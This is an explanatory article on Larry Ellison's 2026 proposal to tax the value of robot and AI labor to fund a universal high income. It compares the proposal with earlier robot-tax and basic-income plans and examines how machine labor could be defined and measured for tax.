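# Larry Ellison's October 2026 proposal to tax machine labor and fund a universal income

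## What Ellison proposed and the terms needed to follow it

Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, proposed in October 2026 that governments tax the value of the work that robots and AI do, instead of taxing human labor. The revenue would fund a high income for everyone. He outlined the idea in an onstage conversation and gave no figures.

The proposal responds to an old worry that automation will reduce tax revenue. Governments raise much of their revenue from wages, through income tax and through payroll taxes, the charges on each paycheck that typically pay for pensions and health insurance. If machines take over a large part of paid work, wages and the revenue from them will fall just as more people need support. One possible remedy is a robot tax, a loose name for any tax on automation, whether a government charges it on robots, on AI services, on the wages they replace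 or on the profits they bring. Ellison's version would tax machine labor, meaning work that robots or AI systems do, especially work that an employer pays or could pay a person to do.

### The keynote of 27 October 2026

Ellison, who is 82, is Oracle's chairman and chief technology officer. He spoke in Las Vegas at Oracle AI World, the company's annual conference, which ran from 25 to 28 October according to the Japanese trade site Cloud Watch (2026), in *「Oracle AI World 2026」2日目*. His keynote on 27 October was mainly about health. Bruce (2026) reports in *Larry Ellison's AI pitch to Epic hospitals* that he used part of it to pitch Oracle's AI modules to hospitals that already keep their patient records in software from a competitor, Epic.

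After Ellison's opening remarks, he was joined by Seema Verma, who runs Oracle's health and life sciences business and previously headed the federal agency in charge of Medicare and Medicaid, the two big American public health insurance programs. In *רוב סוגי הסרטן ייעלמו בתוך 10 שנים*, an article for the Israeli news site ynet, Or-El (2026) reports that Verma asked Ellison why health care mattered so much to him. Ellison answered that his mother had died of cancer during his first year at the University of Illinois. He then predicted that most kinds of cancer would disappear within five years, and certainly within ten. Or-El distinguishes this forecast from accepted medical opinion.

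Ellison raised the tax idea later in the same conversation, in a short passage of a talk about something else. Two of the more detailed accounts are translations of his remarks, into Hebrew by Or-El (2026) in *החזון של אורקל* and into Spanish by Montoro (2026) in *Podemos tener un ingreso universal por producto*. They differ on what exactly he wanted to tax. That difference matters a good deal, and any single word in either translation is weak evidence of what he meant.

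### From robot surgeons to a universal income

Ellison's argument starts with machines taking over more of the work. In his fullest example, surgery, he argued that a robot may be able to see a tumor cell by cell, cut out the cancerous cells and leave the healthy tissue around them almost untouched. According to Or-El, he added that such robots would go from doing the job well to doing it almost perfectly, and at a lower cost. He also described robots that build houses far more cheaply than people do and take on more and more of the tasks people would rather avoid.

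Montoro adds the example of aircraft autopilots, which take over certain tasks and lower running costs. In this account, Ellison described robots as better tools that make their users more productive, and did not predict the end of human work.

Autopilots are an awkward example for someone who wants to replace taxes on labor. Airlines have used them for generations, and they handle much of the flying, but passenger jets still have two pilots whose salaries the government taxes. A robot that operated on patients without a surgeon would leave no surgeon's salary to tax. Whether machines mostly assist workers or replace them over the next decades will largely determine how much machine labor there is to tax and how badly a government needs the money.

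In Or-El's version of the tax proposal, Ellison wants governments to stop taxing human work and tax the economic value that robots produce. In Montoro's, he reasons that governments already tax whatever people produce, and that they should now move from taxing human labor to taxing value added. A firm's value added is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. Montoro's Spanish text has Ellison speaking of value-added tax returns. Since a return is a form for reporting tax, he most likely meant value added itself or the tax on it, which most countries have but the United States does not have at the national level.

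The last step is the payment, which Ellison called a "Universal High Income". Elon Musk was already using the phrase in 2023 (Fortune, 2023), and it implies more than a basic living. Ellison claimed that everyone would end up richer. *Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison thinks AI could make us all rich* (Hale, 2026) quotes him on a world that AI makes "healthier and wealthier", with the condition that governments will need to change. *AI will bring in universal income and everyone will get wealthier* (Nagraj, 2026) reports the same promise in its headline.

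Or-El attributes to Ellison only the claim that the change will happen within our lifetimes, which for a twenty-year-old reader could mean the 2080s. The keynote's figure of "five to 10 years", in Nagraj's English, is his forecast for cancer, not the tax. The remark about lifetimes does not settle how gradually a government should introduce such a change. That is a question of policy design, and a government might well want to spread it over a decade or more.

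### What the outline leaves open

The proposal, as reported, lacks the detail needed to draft a law. Neither Or-El nor Montoro reports a tax rate, the size of the payment, who would receive it or which government should act. What would be taxed is also vague.

Economists call that thing the tax base: whatever a government charges a tax on, such as wages, profits or sales. The choice of base does most of the work in a proposal like Ellison's, and an invented firm shows why. Suppose it sells $1 million of goods a year and buys $400,000 of materials and services from other firms, so that its value added is $600,000. It pays $450,000 of that in wages and has $150,000 left for its owners. Now it brings in robots, and its wage bill drops to $150,000. (Leave aside what the robots cost.)

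| What the government taxes | Before the robots | After the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $450,000 | $150,000 |
| Value added | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Value that the robots produce | $0 | Some part of $600,000, but which part? |

A tax on wages loses two thirds of its base, while a tax on value added keeps its whole base because it doesn't depend on who or what does the work. That is an advantage, and Ellison may have had such a tax in mind if Montoro's version is the closer one. But it would hardly be a tax on robots, since it taxes a hairdresser at the same rate as a warehouse with no people in it. A tax on the value that robots produce, which is Or-El's version, would single out automation, but somebody would have to work out how much of the $600,000 came from the robots and how much came from the remaining staff, the building, the brand and management.

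The word "instead" can be read in two ways. Taken literally, it means governments would give up their taxes on labor. The new tax would then have to replace all of that revenue, which already pays for schools, pensions and armies, before it could fund a universal income. If Ellison meant only that the new tax should grow as labor taxes shrink, it would have less revenue to replace. Neither account makes clear which he intended, and the two readings require very different tax rates.

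A tax rate doesn't show who bears the tax. Tax incidence describes who ends up poorer because of a tax, which may not be the person who pays it to the government. Suppose a government charges a hospital $100 for every operation that a robot performs. The hospital may then raise its fees, hold down its nurses' pay, or negotiate a cheaper lease with the robot's manufacturer. Patients and their insurers bear the tax in the first case, nurses in the second, and the manufacturer's shareholders in the third. Whether the rich owners of robots would end up paying for everybody else under Ellison's proposal depends on how easily each of the people involved can pass the cost on.

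The form of the payment is just as unclear. A universal basic income is an equal regular payment to everyone, regardless of income or work, and Ellison's phrase "high income for everyone" sounds like a more generous version. A government could also take the phrase to mean an income floor, and send money only to people who would otherwise fall below it. One way to do that is a negative income tax, which most people associate with the economist Milton Friedman. Under it, people below a set income receive money through the tax system instead of paying tax. Or-El's summary of the proposal does not mention Friedman or say that Ellison chose between an equal payment and a floor. The choice has large consequences for the budget, because an equal payment also goes to people who already have high incomes.

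Paying "everyone" requires deciding whether that means citizens or all residents, whether it includes children, and which government pays. Ellison spoke of governments in general, but a robot can work in one country, run on software from a second and belong to a company in a third. In the same conversation, he promised that the new cancer treatments would reach the whole world, explicitly including poorer countries, and not just rich people in New York or California. The accounts leave it unclear whether a country with few robots of its own would receive any of the income.

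### His position a year earlier

Ellison had argued at the same conference in 2025 that AI would not make people redundant. He called AI "an incredible tool" and disagreed with those who think it is "going to replace human beings and all of our human endeavours", according to a news agency report carried by Rediff, *AI to Enhance, Not Replace*. He said it would help scientists, surgeons, engineers and teachers do their jobs better.

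Ellison's view of the machines seems to have changed little between 2025 and 2026, though his conclusion about taxes is new. In 2025 he rejected the idea of machines replacing all human work. Or-El reports that he predicted in 2026 that robots will do a considerable part of it, which is compatible with his earlier position. Even in 2025 he expected that "robots will be much better surgeons than human beings", as The National (2025) reported, and Constellation Research's *Oracle CTO Larry Ellison on AI use cases for healthcare* lists precision surgery by robots among the uses he described then.

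That conclusion is in tension with Ellison's description of AI as a tool that makes people better at their jobs. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to people for working. If a country earns $100 and $60 of it goes to employees as pay, its labor share is 60%. When a better tool makes a worker more productive, the worker may earn more, and the labor share can hold steady or even rise. Taxes on wages then keep working and don't need to be replaced. When a machine does the job without the worker, the pay stops and the income goes to the machine's owner, so the labor share falls unless people find new work at similar pay. Ellison's tax makes most sense in the second case, if the labor share falls a long way, but his description of AI fits the first. Perhaps he expects both to happen, in different occupations, but then the size of the problem depends on the mixture, which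 he did not estimate.

### Oracle's interest in the question

Oracle sells machine labor, or at least the means to produce it. It rents out computing power for AI, and at the time of the 2025 keynote it was building a data center in Texas with more than 450,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Oracle at AI World 2025* (2025). At the 2026 event, Cloud Watch reports, Oracle announced that it would bring Google's AI chips into its cloud and launched a product with OpenAI called AI Workspace. It also sells the business software in which AI now does office work. Cormac Watters, an Oracle senior vice president, told Or-El that about 80% of customers of Fusion, Oracle's suite of business applications, used AI tools, up from about 25% a year earlier.

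One of the new products for those customers is a fair example of what a tax collector would have to deal with. Fusion Claw lets AI agents carry out complex business tasks within the limits a company sets for its staff. Or-El explains that if an employee may approve payments of up to $100,000, an agent acting for that employee has the same ceiling, and is supposed to stop and ask a human when a task goes beyond its permissions. This is plainly machine labor, even though no robot is involved, because companies have always paid clerks to do it.

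In June, IBTimes UK's *Larry Ellison's AI Fortune Keeps Growing While Oracle Cuts Jobs* (2026) reported that Oracle was cutting staff while it spent heavily on AI infrastructure and its shares rose. By early August, the company's huge bet on AI had pushed the shares down and reduced Ellison's fortune by $207 billion, according to Schelp's *Larry Ellison, amigo de Trump, fica US$ 207 bi mais 'pobre'* (2026). Two weeks later, Puri's *Larry Ellison's AI Bet Made Him Richer Than Musk* (2026) put Oracle's debt at $129.5 billion and noted that the company's strategy depends on future demand for AI.

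So Ellison needs businesses to buy a great deal of AI, and people who fear for their jobs may welcome that more if they are promised a share of the gains. Mike Sicilia, Oracle's co-chief executive, had a similar message at the same event. Hale (2026), in *Oracle co-CEO Mike Sicilia questions whether all of today's work will be 'necessary'*, quotes him as saying that AI will "give people more time to be human". Oracle's interest doesn't make the tax a bad idea, but it is a reason to examine which tax Ellison has in mind, because the possible taxes would affect Oracle very differently. A charge on AI services or on the work of AI agents would fall directly on what the company sells. An ordinary value-added tax would not, since most businesses can reclaim the tax on what they buy from other firms, and the final consumer bears the cost. If Montoro's version is right, Ellison proposed the kind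 of tax that an AI company would find easiest to accept.

### Reactions

Responses to the tax itself from named people are hard to find. Montoro says that the idea of a universal income linked to AI lacks unanimous support outside the technology industry, which is surely true but not very informative. Or-El is more sympathetic, and points out that self-driving cars and ChatGPT would also have sounded like science fiction a few decades ago. That is a decent reply to people who doubt the robots will ever come, but it doesn't address whether a legislature would tax them heavily and hand out the money.

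At the conference, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI and one of Oracle's guests, gave the closest thing to an answer from a prominent figure. He warned that the road to such a future is full of dangers. As Or-El summarizes it, the warning did not address taxes.

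## Earlier robot-tax proposals and what became of them

Politicians, economists and executives have argued about taxing automation since at least 2016, and much of what they said also applies to Ellison's proposal. The debate has led to very little legislation. The one measure that newspapers regularly call a robot tax was a small cut to a tax break in South Korea.

### The European Parliament's vote

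In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a report on robots and the law. Much of it concerned who should pay when a robot causes harm. Shiller (2017) recounts in *Taxing robots?* that Delvaux also raised the possibility of making companies report how much robotics and AI contributed to their results, for use in calculating taxes and social security contributions. That is close to the version of Ellison's idea that Or-El reports, a tax on the economic value that robots produce, which would also require someone to report that value.

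In January 2017, the legal affairs committee sent the full Parliament a cautious text, Delvaux's (2017) *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. It asked lawmakers to examine either a tax on the work a robot performs or a fee for using and maintaining one. The money would support and retrain people whose jobs robots had reduced or eliminated. Delvaux did not specify a rate. Her draft also urged member states to seriously consider a basic income, according to Basic Income News (2017).

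Parliament removed both ideas on 16 February 2017. The resolution it adopted, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), still contains a warning that robotics may concentrate wealth in the hands of a minority, but it doesn't include the passage about a tax. Prodhan (2017), reporting for Reuters, gives the vote on the whole amended report as 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. The resolution was only a recommendation, which the European Commission could decline if it gave reasons. The deleted passage had only suggested looking into a robot tax, so Parliament never voted on an actual one.

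The International Federation of Robotics, which represents the industry, welcomed the decision and said a robot tax would have hurt competitiveness and employment. It pointed to the German car industry, which has many robots and many jobs. That is weak evidence, since a carmaker with strong sales can afford both. According to EU Reporter, Delvaux blamed the decision on what she called a right-wing coalition of the liberal, center-right and conservative groups, which she said had refused to consider possible job losses.

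### Gates's robot tax and Summers's objections

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates took up the idea in the same month. In an interview, he imagined a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work and pays income tax and social security tax on that income (Delaney 2017, *Bill Gates*). If a robot takes over the job, Gates said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level."

Gates was vague about how the tax would work. He thought some of the money could come from the profits that firms make by saving labor and some from a direct tax on robots, according to *Taxing robots?* (2017), a survey of economists' reactions by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. He wanted governments to use the money to pay people to look after the elderly, teach smaller classes and help children with special needs, all jobs in which he thought human empathy was hard to replace. He was also willing to slow automation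 somewhat while governments found out which programs helped the communities it hit hardest.

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, replied in March with *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical* (Summers, 2017). He agreed with Gates that the problem was grave but called his solution "profoundly misguided".

Summers saw no logic in singling out robots for destroying jobs. Airport kiosks, word processors and mobile banking also save labor, and vaccines destroy jobs in medicine by preventing disease. The objection of his that has held up best is his doubt that anyone could separate machines that replace workers from machines that make workers more productive, or that the Internal Revenue Service could administer the distinction even if experts could draw it. Gates had partly conceded this point in his interview when he asked what you would call self-ordering in restaurants.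 Bruegel reports that Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, predicted that manufacturers would respond to a tax on installing robots by building the AI into other machinery.

Summers also argued that machines often do a job better as well as more cheaply. Nine years before Ellison used surgery as his main example, Summers wrote that robots were already helping surgeons perform some operations better than they could on their own. Inventors keep only a small part of the benefit of good inventions because competitors copy them, and Summers thought this made the case for subsidizing such machines as strong as the case for taxing them.

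The economist Robert Shiller, replying to critics of the tax in general, pointed to a harm that the machines' owners don't bear. People who lose their jobs often lose their place in society as well, and when enough of them do, the whole community suffers. Governments tax alcohol for a similar reason. Summers and Shiller are probably both right about the effects they describe, but neither measured them, so their arguments don't establish whether a given robot should be taxed or subsidized.

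Summers's most fundamental objection was that a robot tax shrinks the economy when the government could instead let it grow and share out the gains. He gave the example of 50 people who can produce robots that do the work of 100, and wrote that a high enough tax would stop anyone from building the robots.

Whether a tax is "sufficiently high" to stop the robots from being built depends on how much they save. If each worker costs $50,000 a year, robots that replace 50 people save $2.5 million a year. They would still be well worth building with a yearly tax of $500,000, but not with one of $3 million. Even a low tax stops projects that would barely pay for themselves, but society loses least when those don't go ahead. Shiller had in mind a low, possibly temporary tax, with the revenue going to wage insurance for people who have to change careers. He pointed out that every tax a government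 can realistically charge discourages something. A robot tax therefore can't be ruled out just because it discourages robots.

Shiller also questioned whether governments would ever share the gains. He argued that steeper income taxes and a basic income lacked broad support, and that governments that raise taxes on high incomes, usually in wartime, tend to lower them again. He expected voters to accept a tax on robots more readily than a tax on successful people. That was a guess, and the European Parliament's vote a few weeks earlier gave it little support. But Summers's case relies on governments redistributing the gains, and he gave no reason to expect that they would.

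Gates answered his critics in an August 2026 essay. He now accepts that the tax is not economically efficient, GeekWire reports. But he thinks his critics overlook the value of work to people and society, and that a world with so much innovation can afford "a little inefficiency" to keep people employed, according to Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*. This is a coherent answer to Summers, but it doesn't help Ellison's case because he wants the robots to do the work.

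Summers also warned that taxes on technology would drive production abroad, an objection Shiller did not address. According to Bruegel, the economist Tyler Cowen added that instead of hiring local workers, employers might spend more on energy and transport to make goods in another country and ship them home. This is a serious problem for a tax on factory robots but a much smaller one for a tax on what people buy within a country, wherever it was made.

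Several other critics in those years thought that automation was too slow. Noah Smith, an economics columnist, cited stagnating productivity and falling business investment. ITIF's *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019) made the same argument and added that a wave of retirements was coming. Robert Seamans of New York University warned that where robots complement workers, a robot tax would reduce hiring and slow wage growth, though he said he based this on the data available in 2017. Gates's essay starts from the opposite worry, that machines will replace people too quickly, and critics who relied on slow automation would have to argue their case again using current figures.

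The distinction that matters most for Ellison is Cowen's, between taxing robots for revenue and taxing them for some further reason. Writing on Marginal Revolution (2017), he thought the need for revenue would probably require some taxes on capital, including robots, and asked whether governments had a reason to tax robots more than that. Most of Summers's objections are to the extra tax. They have much less force against a government that needs the money and taxes robots along with everything else.

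### South Korea's smaller tax break

South Korea gave companies a tax credit for buying equipment that raises productivity. They could subtract between 3% and 7% of what they spent from their tax bills, with the highest rate for the smallest firms. The credit was due to expire at the end of 2017. In August of that year the government announced that it would extend the credit to 2019 but lower the rate for larger firms by up to two percentage points. The press called the reduction the world's first robot tax.

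The measure reduced a subsidy for automation. A large manufacturer that bought $1 million worth of automated equipment got $20,000 less back than before, and paid no tax on the robots it already had. The government didn't reserve the savings for people who had lost their jobs.

Korean firms' later robot purchases are poor evidence of what a robot tax does, because the same government raised the minimum wage by 16.4% in January 2018. That gave employers a far stronger reason to automate than the smaller credit gave them to hold back. The International Federation of Robotics counted 631 industrial robots for every 10,000 Korean manufacturing workers in 2016 and 1,012 in 2023, the highest density in the world in both years. The government later raised the credit's rates again for a time to encourage investment, and in 2021 it merged the credit into a general one.

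### Candidates who promised a payment

Ellison's combination of a tax on machines and a payment to everyone dates back at least to the 2017 French presidential election. Benoît Hamon ran on taxing robots and a universal basic income, though il manifesto notes that the income was only for people under 25. He won the Socialist primary, then came fifth in the election with about 6% of the vote.

Andrew Yang, an American entrepreneur, argued in his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination that automation was destroying jobs. He promised every adult $1,000 a month, to be funded largely by a new 10% value-added tax rather than a tax specifically on robots. He dropped out in February 2020. If Ellison meant a tax on value added, Yang's plan is the closest American precedent, though unlike Ellison's it specified a tax rate and a monthly payment.

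Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York and another candidate for the nomination, proposed in September 2019 that large companies pay five years of payroll taxes up front on each job they eliminated through automation. For a job paying $50,000 a year, the employer and employee shares together would have come to $38,250. The plan's weakness was that a new company that never hired anyone would have eliminated no jobs and so paid nothing, even while taking customers from an older firm with employees. De Blasio left the race that same month.

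Varoufakis preferred a "universal basic dividend" to a robot tax. As Bruegel describes it, when a company sold new shares to the public, a fixed portion would go into a public trust, which would pay the returns to all citizens equally. The government would not need to know which profits came from robots.

### Proposals from AI and technology leaders

Sam Altman of OpenAI worked out a similar idea in more detail in his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He expected AI to do most of the work people now do and concluded that governments should tax capital rather than labor. Companies above a certain size would give shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year to what he called the American Equity Fund. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in cash. Every adult citizen would receive money and shares each year.

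Altman valued American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in ten years, then subtracted about 15% because the tax itself would make them less valuable. That leaves $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that amount would raise $3.4 trillion, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. Altman's own figure was $13,500. The payment depends on his forecast of share and land prices, and would be half as large if they stayed flat.

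There is a good reason for the land tax, odd as it looks in an essay about AI. In 2017 a writer for *The Economist* argued, in Bruegel's summary, that robots might be the wrong thing to tax because abundant machines would earn no greater a share of the gains than abundant workers. If anyone can rent a competent robot cheaply, its owner won't earn much from it. The money will go to the owners of scarce things, of which land is the classic example.

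OpenAI returned to the subject in April 2026, six months before Ellison's keynote, with *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The company suggested relying more on taxes on capital as wages became a less dependable source of revenue, mentioned taxes on automated labor as something to explore, and proposed a public wealth fund.

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" to the news site Axios. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes, but the tax would apply to revenue. Each time an AI company earned money from the use of a model, perhaps 3% of that revenue would go to the government for redistribution. Amodei said this was obviously not in his own economic interest. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he was less specific and argued for progressive taxation, either in general or aimed at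 AI companies. He also warned billionaires that they would get a badly designed tax if they did not support a well-designed one.

Elon Musk's version of a universal high income doesn't rely on a tax and is closer to printing money. In an April 2026 post on X, Musk called for checks from the federal government and argued that they would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods faster than the supply of money. He also predicts that money will eventually stop mattering. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla as saying this will come true by 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance."

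Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote about taxes in September. *Refounding America*, published in The Information, starts from the premise that major technological revolutions should make a society renegotiate its basic economic contract. The Information lists labor income and capital gains among the article's subjects, so Khosla is probably concerned with how the law treats people who live on wages compared with those who live on investments. Ellison's proposal raises the same issue, though he talked about robots rather than shareholders.

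### Washington and the return of Gates's tax

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a robot tax in an October 2025 report written by his staff on the Senate health, education and labor committee. Large corporations would pay the tax, and the money would go to workers harmed by AI. He didn't specify a rate or say how the government would measure automation. The report also called for a 32-hour week without a loss of pay. Its headline figure, that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, deserves very little weight because it came from asking ChatGPT which occupations were at risk. Sanders was in the committee's minority and could not have moved a bill through it alone.

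Gates's August 2026 essay got more attention. He now wants to tax AI tokens as well as robots, and he criticizes existing law more sharply. An employer pays payroll taxes on a worker's earnings but can usually write off a robot right away, so Gates says the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *'I'm in favor of taxes,' says Nvidia's Jensen Huang*).

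Part of this is misleading, because employers also deduct wages as a business expense, and an immediate write-off only gives robots the same treatment. The payroll tax is a real difference. An American employer pays 7.65% in payroll tax on a $50,000 salary, or $3,825, and none on a robot.

Gates would spend the money on retraining and a stronger safety net for people who lose jobs, hours or wages, and for the places where those losses are concentrated. He also wants to exempt purely beneficial uses of AI, such as making medicine and education cheaper. This exemption has the problem Summers raised in 2017. A hospital that replaces its billing clerks with AI makes medicine cheaper and puts the clerks out of work, and whoever writes the tax would have to classify that use as either beneficial or harmful.

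Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on, disagreed with Gates within two days. He was "perfectly fine" with higher taxes on the very rich. He admitted that AI would disrupt many jobs but expected it to create more than it destroyed, because companies that become more productive grow and hire. Gates thinks this time is different because AI will spread across the whole economy, leaving no industry with room for workers laid off elsewhere, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). The Inquirer adds that the token tax has gained some support, including on Wall Street. Most of the public agrees with Gates about jobs. In a Pew survey that August, 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, and only 5% expected more.

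Others oppose any special tax. Muresiano (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, argues that taxes on tokens and computing power, and funds for displaced workers, would undermine a tax code that has been resilient throughout its history. He has a point as long as income that shifts from wages to profits remains taxable, but payroll taxes don't apply to profits.

By November, Gates was talking about taxing billionaires instead of machines. Ten days after Ellison's keynote, Pringle (2026) reported in *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option* that Gates considers such a tax necessary to deal with inequality in the age of AI. A tax on billionaires avoids having to define a robot, but it reaches only the gains that end up with billionaires.

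### Ellison's proposal beside the others

| Proposal | What the government would tax | Who would pay it | What the money is for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delvaux, 2016–17 | Robots' work, or their use and upkeep | Robot owners | Support and retraining | Parliament removed it |
| Gates, 2017 | Robots, or the profits from saving labor | Firms that automate | Care work, teaching, transition programs | No law; Summers and others objected |
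| Hamon, 2017 | Robots | Not specified | Basic income for people under 25 | Lost the election |
| South Korea, 2017 | Nothing new; smaller credit for equipment | Larger firms that invest | General budget | Took effect, later reversed |
| De Blasio, 2019 | Jobs lost to automation | Large companies | Displaced workers | Left the race |
| Yang, 2019–20 | Value added, at 10% | Firms, with consumers likely to bear it | $1,000 a month for every adult | Left the race |
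| Altman, 2021 | Large companies and private land, at 2.5% of their value | Companies and landowners | Cash and shares for every adult | Remained an essay |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI sales, at perhaps 3% | AI companies | Redistribution | Remained a suggestion |
| Sanders, 2025 | Automation, not defined | Large corporations | Workers harmed by AI | Staff report |
| Gates, 2026 | AI tokens and robots | Firms that use them | Retraining and safety net | Under debate |
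| OpenAI, 2026 | Capital, perhaps automated labor | Companies and investors | Public services | Policy paper |
| Musk, 2023–26 | No tax named | Nobody | High income for everyone | Remained a prediction |
| Ellison, 2026 | Value that robots produce, or value added | Not specified | High income for everyone | Outline only |

Like nearly everyone in the table, Ellison assumes that automation will produce large gains and that the market won't spread them widely enough. He wants the tax to fund a universal income, while Delvaux, Gates and Sanders would use it to help people who lose their jobs. Gates would also use it to slow automation, which partly conflicts with helping those workers, because a tax that stops a firm from buying a robot raises no money from that robot. Ellison avoids this conflict because he wants as many robots as possible, and the universal income depends on them.

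Ellison would also give the money to everyone, whether or not a machine had taken their job. This would cost far more than paying only displaced workers, but officials would not have to decide whether a bookkeeper lost a job to software, a competitor or a recession, as they would under Sanders's and Gates's plans.

The most distinctive part of Ellison's proposal, taxing machines instead of people, is an older idea. Altman wrote in 2021 that governments should tax capital rather than labor, and OpenAI suggested a milder version in 2026. Noah Smith had made a similar argument in 2017. In Bruegel's summary, he wanted governments to tax humans less and redistribute more of the income of robots, and he suggested cutting payroll taxes because they fall hardest on low earners. Such a cut would also reduce the bias Gates complains about, without requiring anyone to define a robot.

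Ellison's proposal seems to be new in the scale of what it combines. Yang would have added a tax to the existing ones to pay for a modest income, and Musk promises a high income without a tax. Ellison, if his words are taken literally, wants to remove the taxes on labor and pay everyone a high income from the tax that replaces them. No other proposal in the table would use one tax for both purposes.

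The existing designs are too small for that. If a company replaced a clerk on $50,000 a year with AI services that cost $5,000, Amodei's 3% tax would raise $150. Payroll taxes on the clerk's salary came to $7,650, counting the employer's and employee's shares. The tax on AI services would need a rate of 153% to replace those alone, before it made up for the clerk's income tax or paid anybody a universal income. Most of the money is in the roughly $49,000 that the company saves, and a tax on its AI spending misses nearly all of that. Some of the savings may become profit, which the government already taxes, and some will reach customers as lower prices.

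## Defining machine labor and measuring its value

A government that wanted a share of those savings would first have to decide what to measure. For human work, the tax office can use the wage that the employer and worker agreed on, which is recorded on the payslip. A machine has no wage, and its price may be a small fraction of what its work is worth to the buyer, since the price depends on what the machine costs to make and how many firms sell it.

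The owner's accounts don't contain the figure either, because people and machines usually produce things together. Suppose a hospital earns $20,000 from an operation that needs both a surgeon and a robot. If either were missing, the hospital would lose the full $20,000, so by that test each of them produced the whole fee. A legislature could set the robot's share at 40%, but an auditor could not find the share by examining the hospital's records.

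Software is harder still, since one AI model may draft letters, check invoices and answer customers for the same firm on the same day. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) consider a payroll tax the most natural way to replace payroll taxes lost to AI, but they find the "pay" of an AI "worker" difficult to measure. They also expect any legal definition of AI to become less effective over time, because firms can relabel a system or change its design slightly so that it falls just outside the definition.

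Xavier Oberson, a Swiss tax lawyer who has argued for taxing robots since 2016, wants a definition that doesn't depend on what the machine looks like. *How taxing robots could help bridge future revenue gaps*, his 2017 article in the OECD Yearbook, proposed covering robots, bots and similar AI alike, and judging them by their autonomy and their effect on human work. Those two criteria can conflict, as with the push-button elevator, which had almost no autonomy but put nearly every elevator operator out of a job.

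### A call center as the test case

A hypothetical call center receives $6 million a year from its clients. It employs 100 people at $50,000 each and spends $400,000 on rent, phone lines and other supplies, which leaves a profit of $600,000. If it replaces all 100 people with an AI service that costs $1 million a year, its profit rises by $4 million.

In the United States, payroll taxes on the old wages came to $765,000. Federal income tax added about $380,000 if the staff were all single and took the standard deduction. The government therefore loses roughly $1.15 million a year if none of the staff finds other work, and nothing if they all find jobs at the same pay. The existing 21% federal tax on corporate profits could recover up to $840,000 from the center's extra profit, for as long as that profit lasts.

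### The wages replaced

*Taxing artificial intelligence* (Oberson, 2024) proposes first taxing companies on a hypothetical salary, the amount they would have paid people to do what their AI does. An assessor would look up what comparable workers earn. For the call center, that is $5 million, and a 20% tax would raise $1 million, close to what the government lost. The center would owe the same even if the AI service cost only $10,000.

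Taxing imaginary income has a precedent in Switzerland, which has long taxed homeowners on the rental value of their own homes, though voters approved abolishing that tax in September 2025. An assessor can value a house from the rents of similar houses nearby, but once AI answers nearly all calls, there will be no similar workers whose wages can be used for comparison. Someone will have to decide whether the old wage should rise with inflation, and for how many years an employer should pay tax on a job that nobody does any more. Oberson also suggests a simpler flat-rate tax, which would avoid the comparison but be less accurate.

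The most-cited case for taxing automation comes from the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider. As Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) recount in *Position*, they start from the premise that governments generally tax capital more lightly than labor, even when the capital does the work, which is much the same bias that Gates complains about. A robot tax would bring the two rates closer together.

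In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence and Robots*, Chand, Kostić and Reis (2020) include a "corporate self-employment tax" among the remedies they take from Abbott and Bogenschneider. A firm would owe extra tax when the ratio of its profit to its staff pay passed a threshold, so auditors would not have to find out why each job disappeared. The call center has 12 cents of profit per dollar of pay before automation, but afterward it has no pay, and the ratio can't be calculated. The law would therefore need a special rule for firms without employees. The formula would also tax a company that has a handful of staff and earns its income from an old drug patent.

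Chand and colleagues reject the comparison between robots and workers because people have free will, creativity and gut feelings. Those differences hardly matter for a tax, because an AI competes with a person for the same money if clients accept its answers in place of the person's. Chand and colleagues make a better objection when they point out that a replaced worker can find another job, in which case the government taxes both the new wage and a hypothetical wage for the old job.

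Employers could avoid the tax by cutting staff before the law took effect, or by closing a call center and hiring an outside firm that had never employed call center staff. An auditor would notice payroll filings falling while sales held steady. But that would prove only that the staff had been replaced, and the replacements may have been workers in Manila rather than machines.

### A charge per robot, computation or token

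Machines look easier to count than to value. Oberson compares a tax on owning robots to existing taxes on cars, planes and dogs. An inspector can count the robot arms in a factory, although a firm might respond to the tax by buying one large robot instead of three small ones.

The inspector would find no robots to count in the call center. The International Federation of Robotics defines industrial robots as programmable "manipulators", according to World Commerce Review's *Do robots dream of paying taxes*, and software doesn't physically manipulate anything. If the law included software, the inspector could count the AI system as one robot, as 100 for the people it replaced, or as 250 for the calls it handles at once on a busy Monday. Depending on the method, a charge of $10,000 per robot would raise anything from zero to $2.5 million.

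Narrower definitions are more workable. Chand and colleagues describe a 2017 bill in Geneva to tax automated checkouts, meaning any device that lets customers pay without help from store staff. Even that definition leaves it unclear whether a customer's own phone would count. The canton's parliament rejected the bill.

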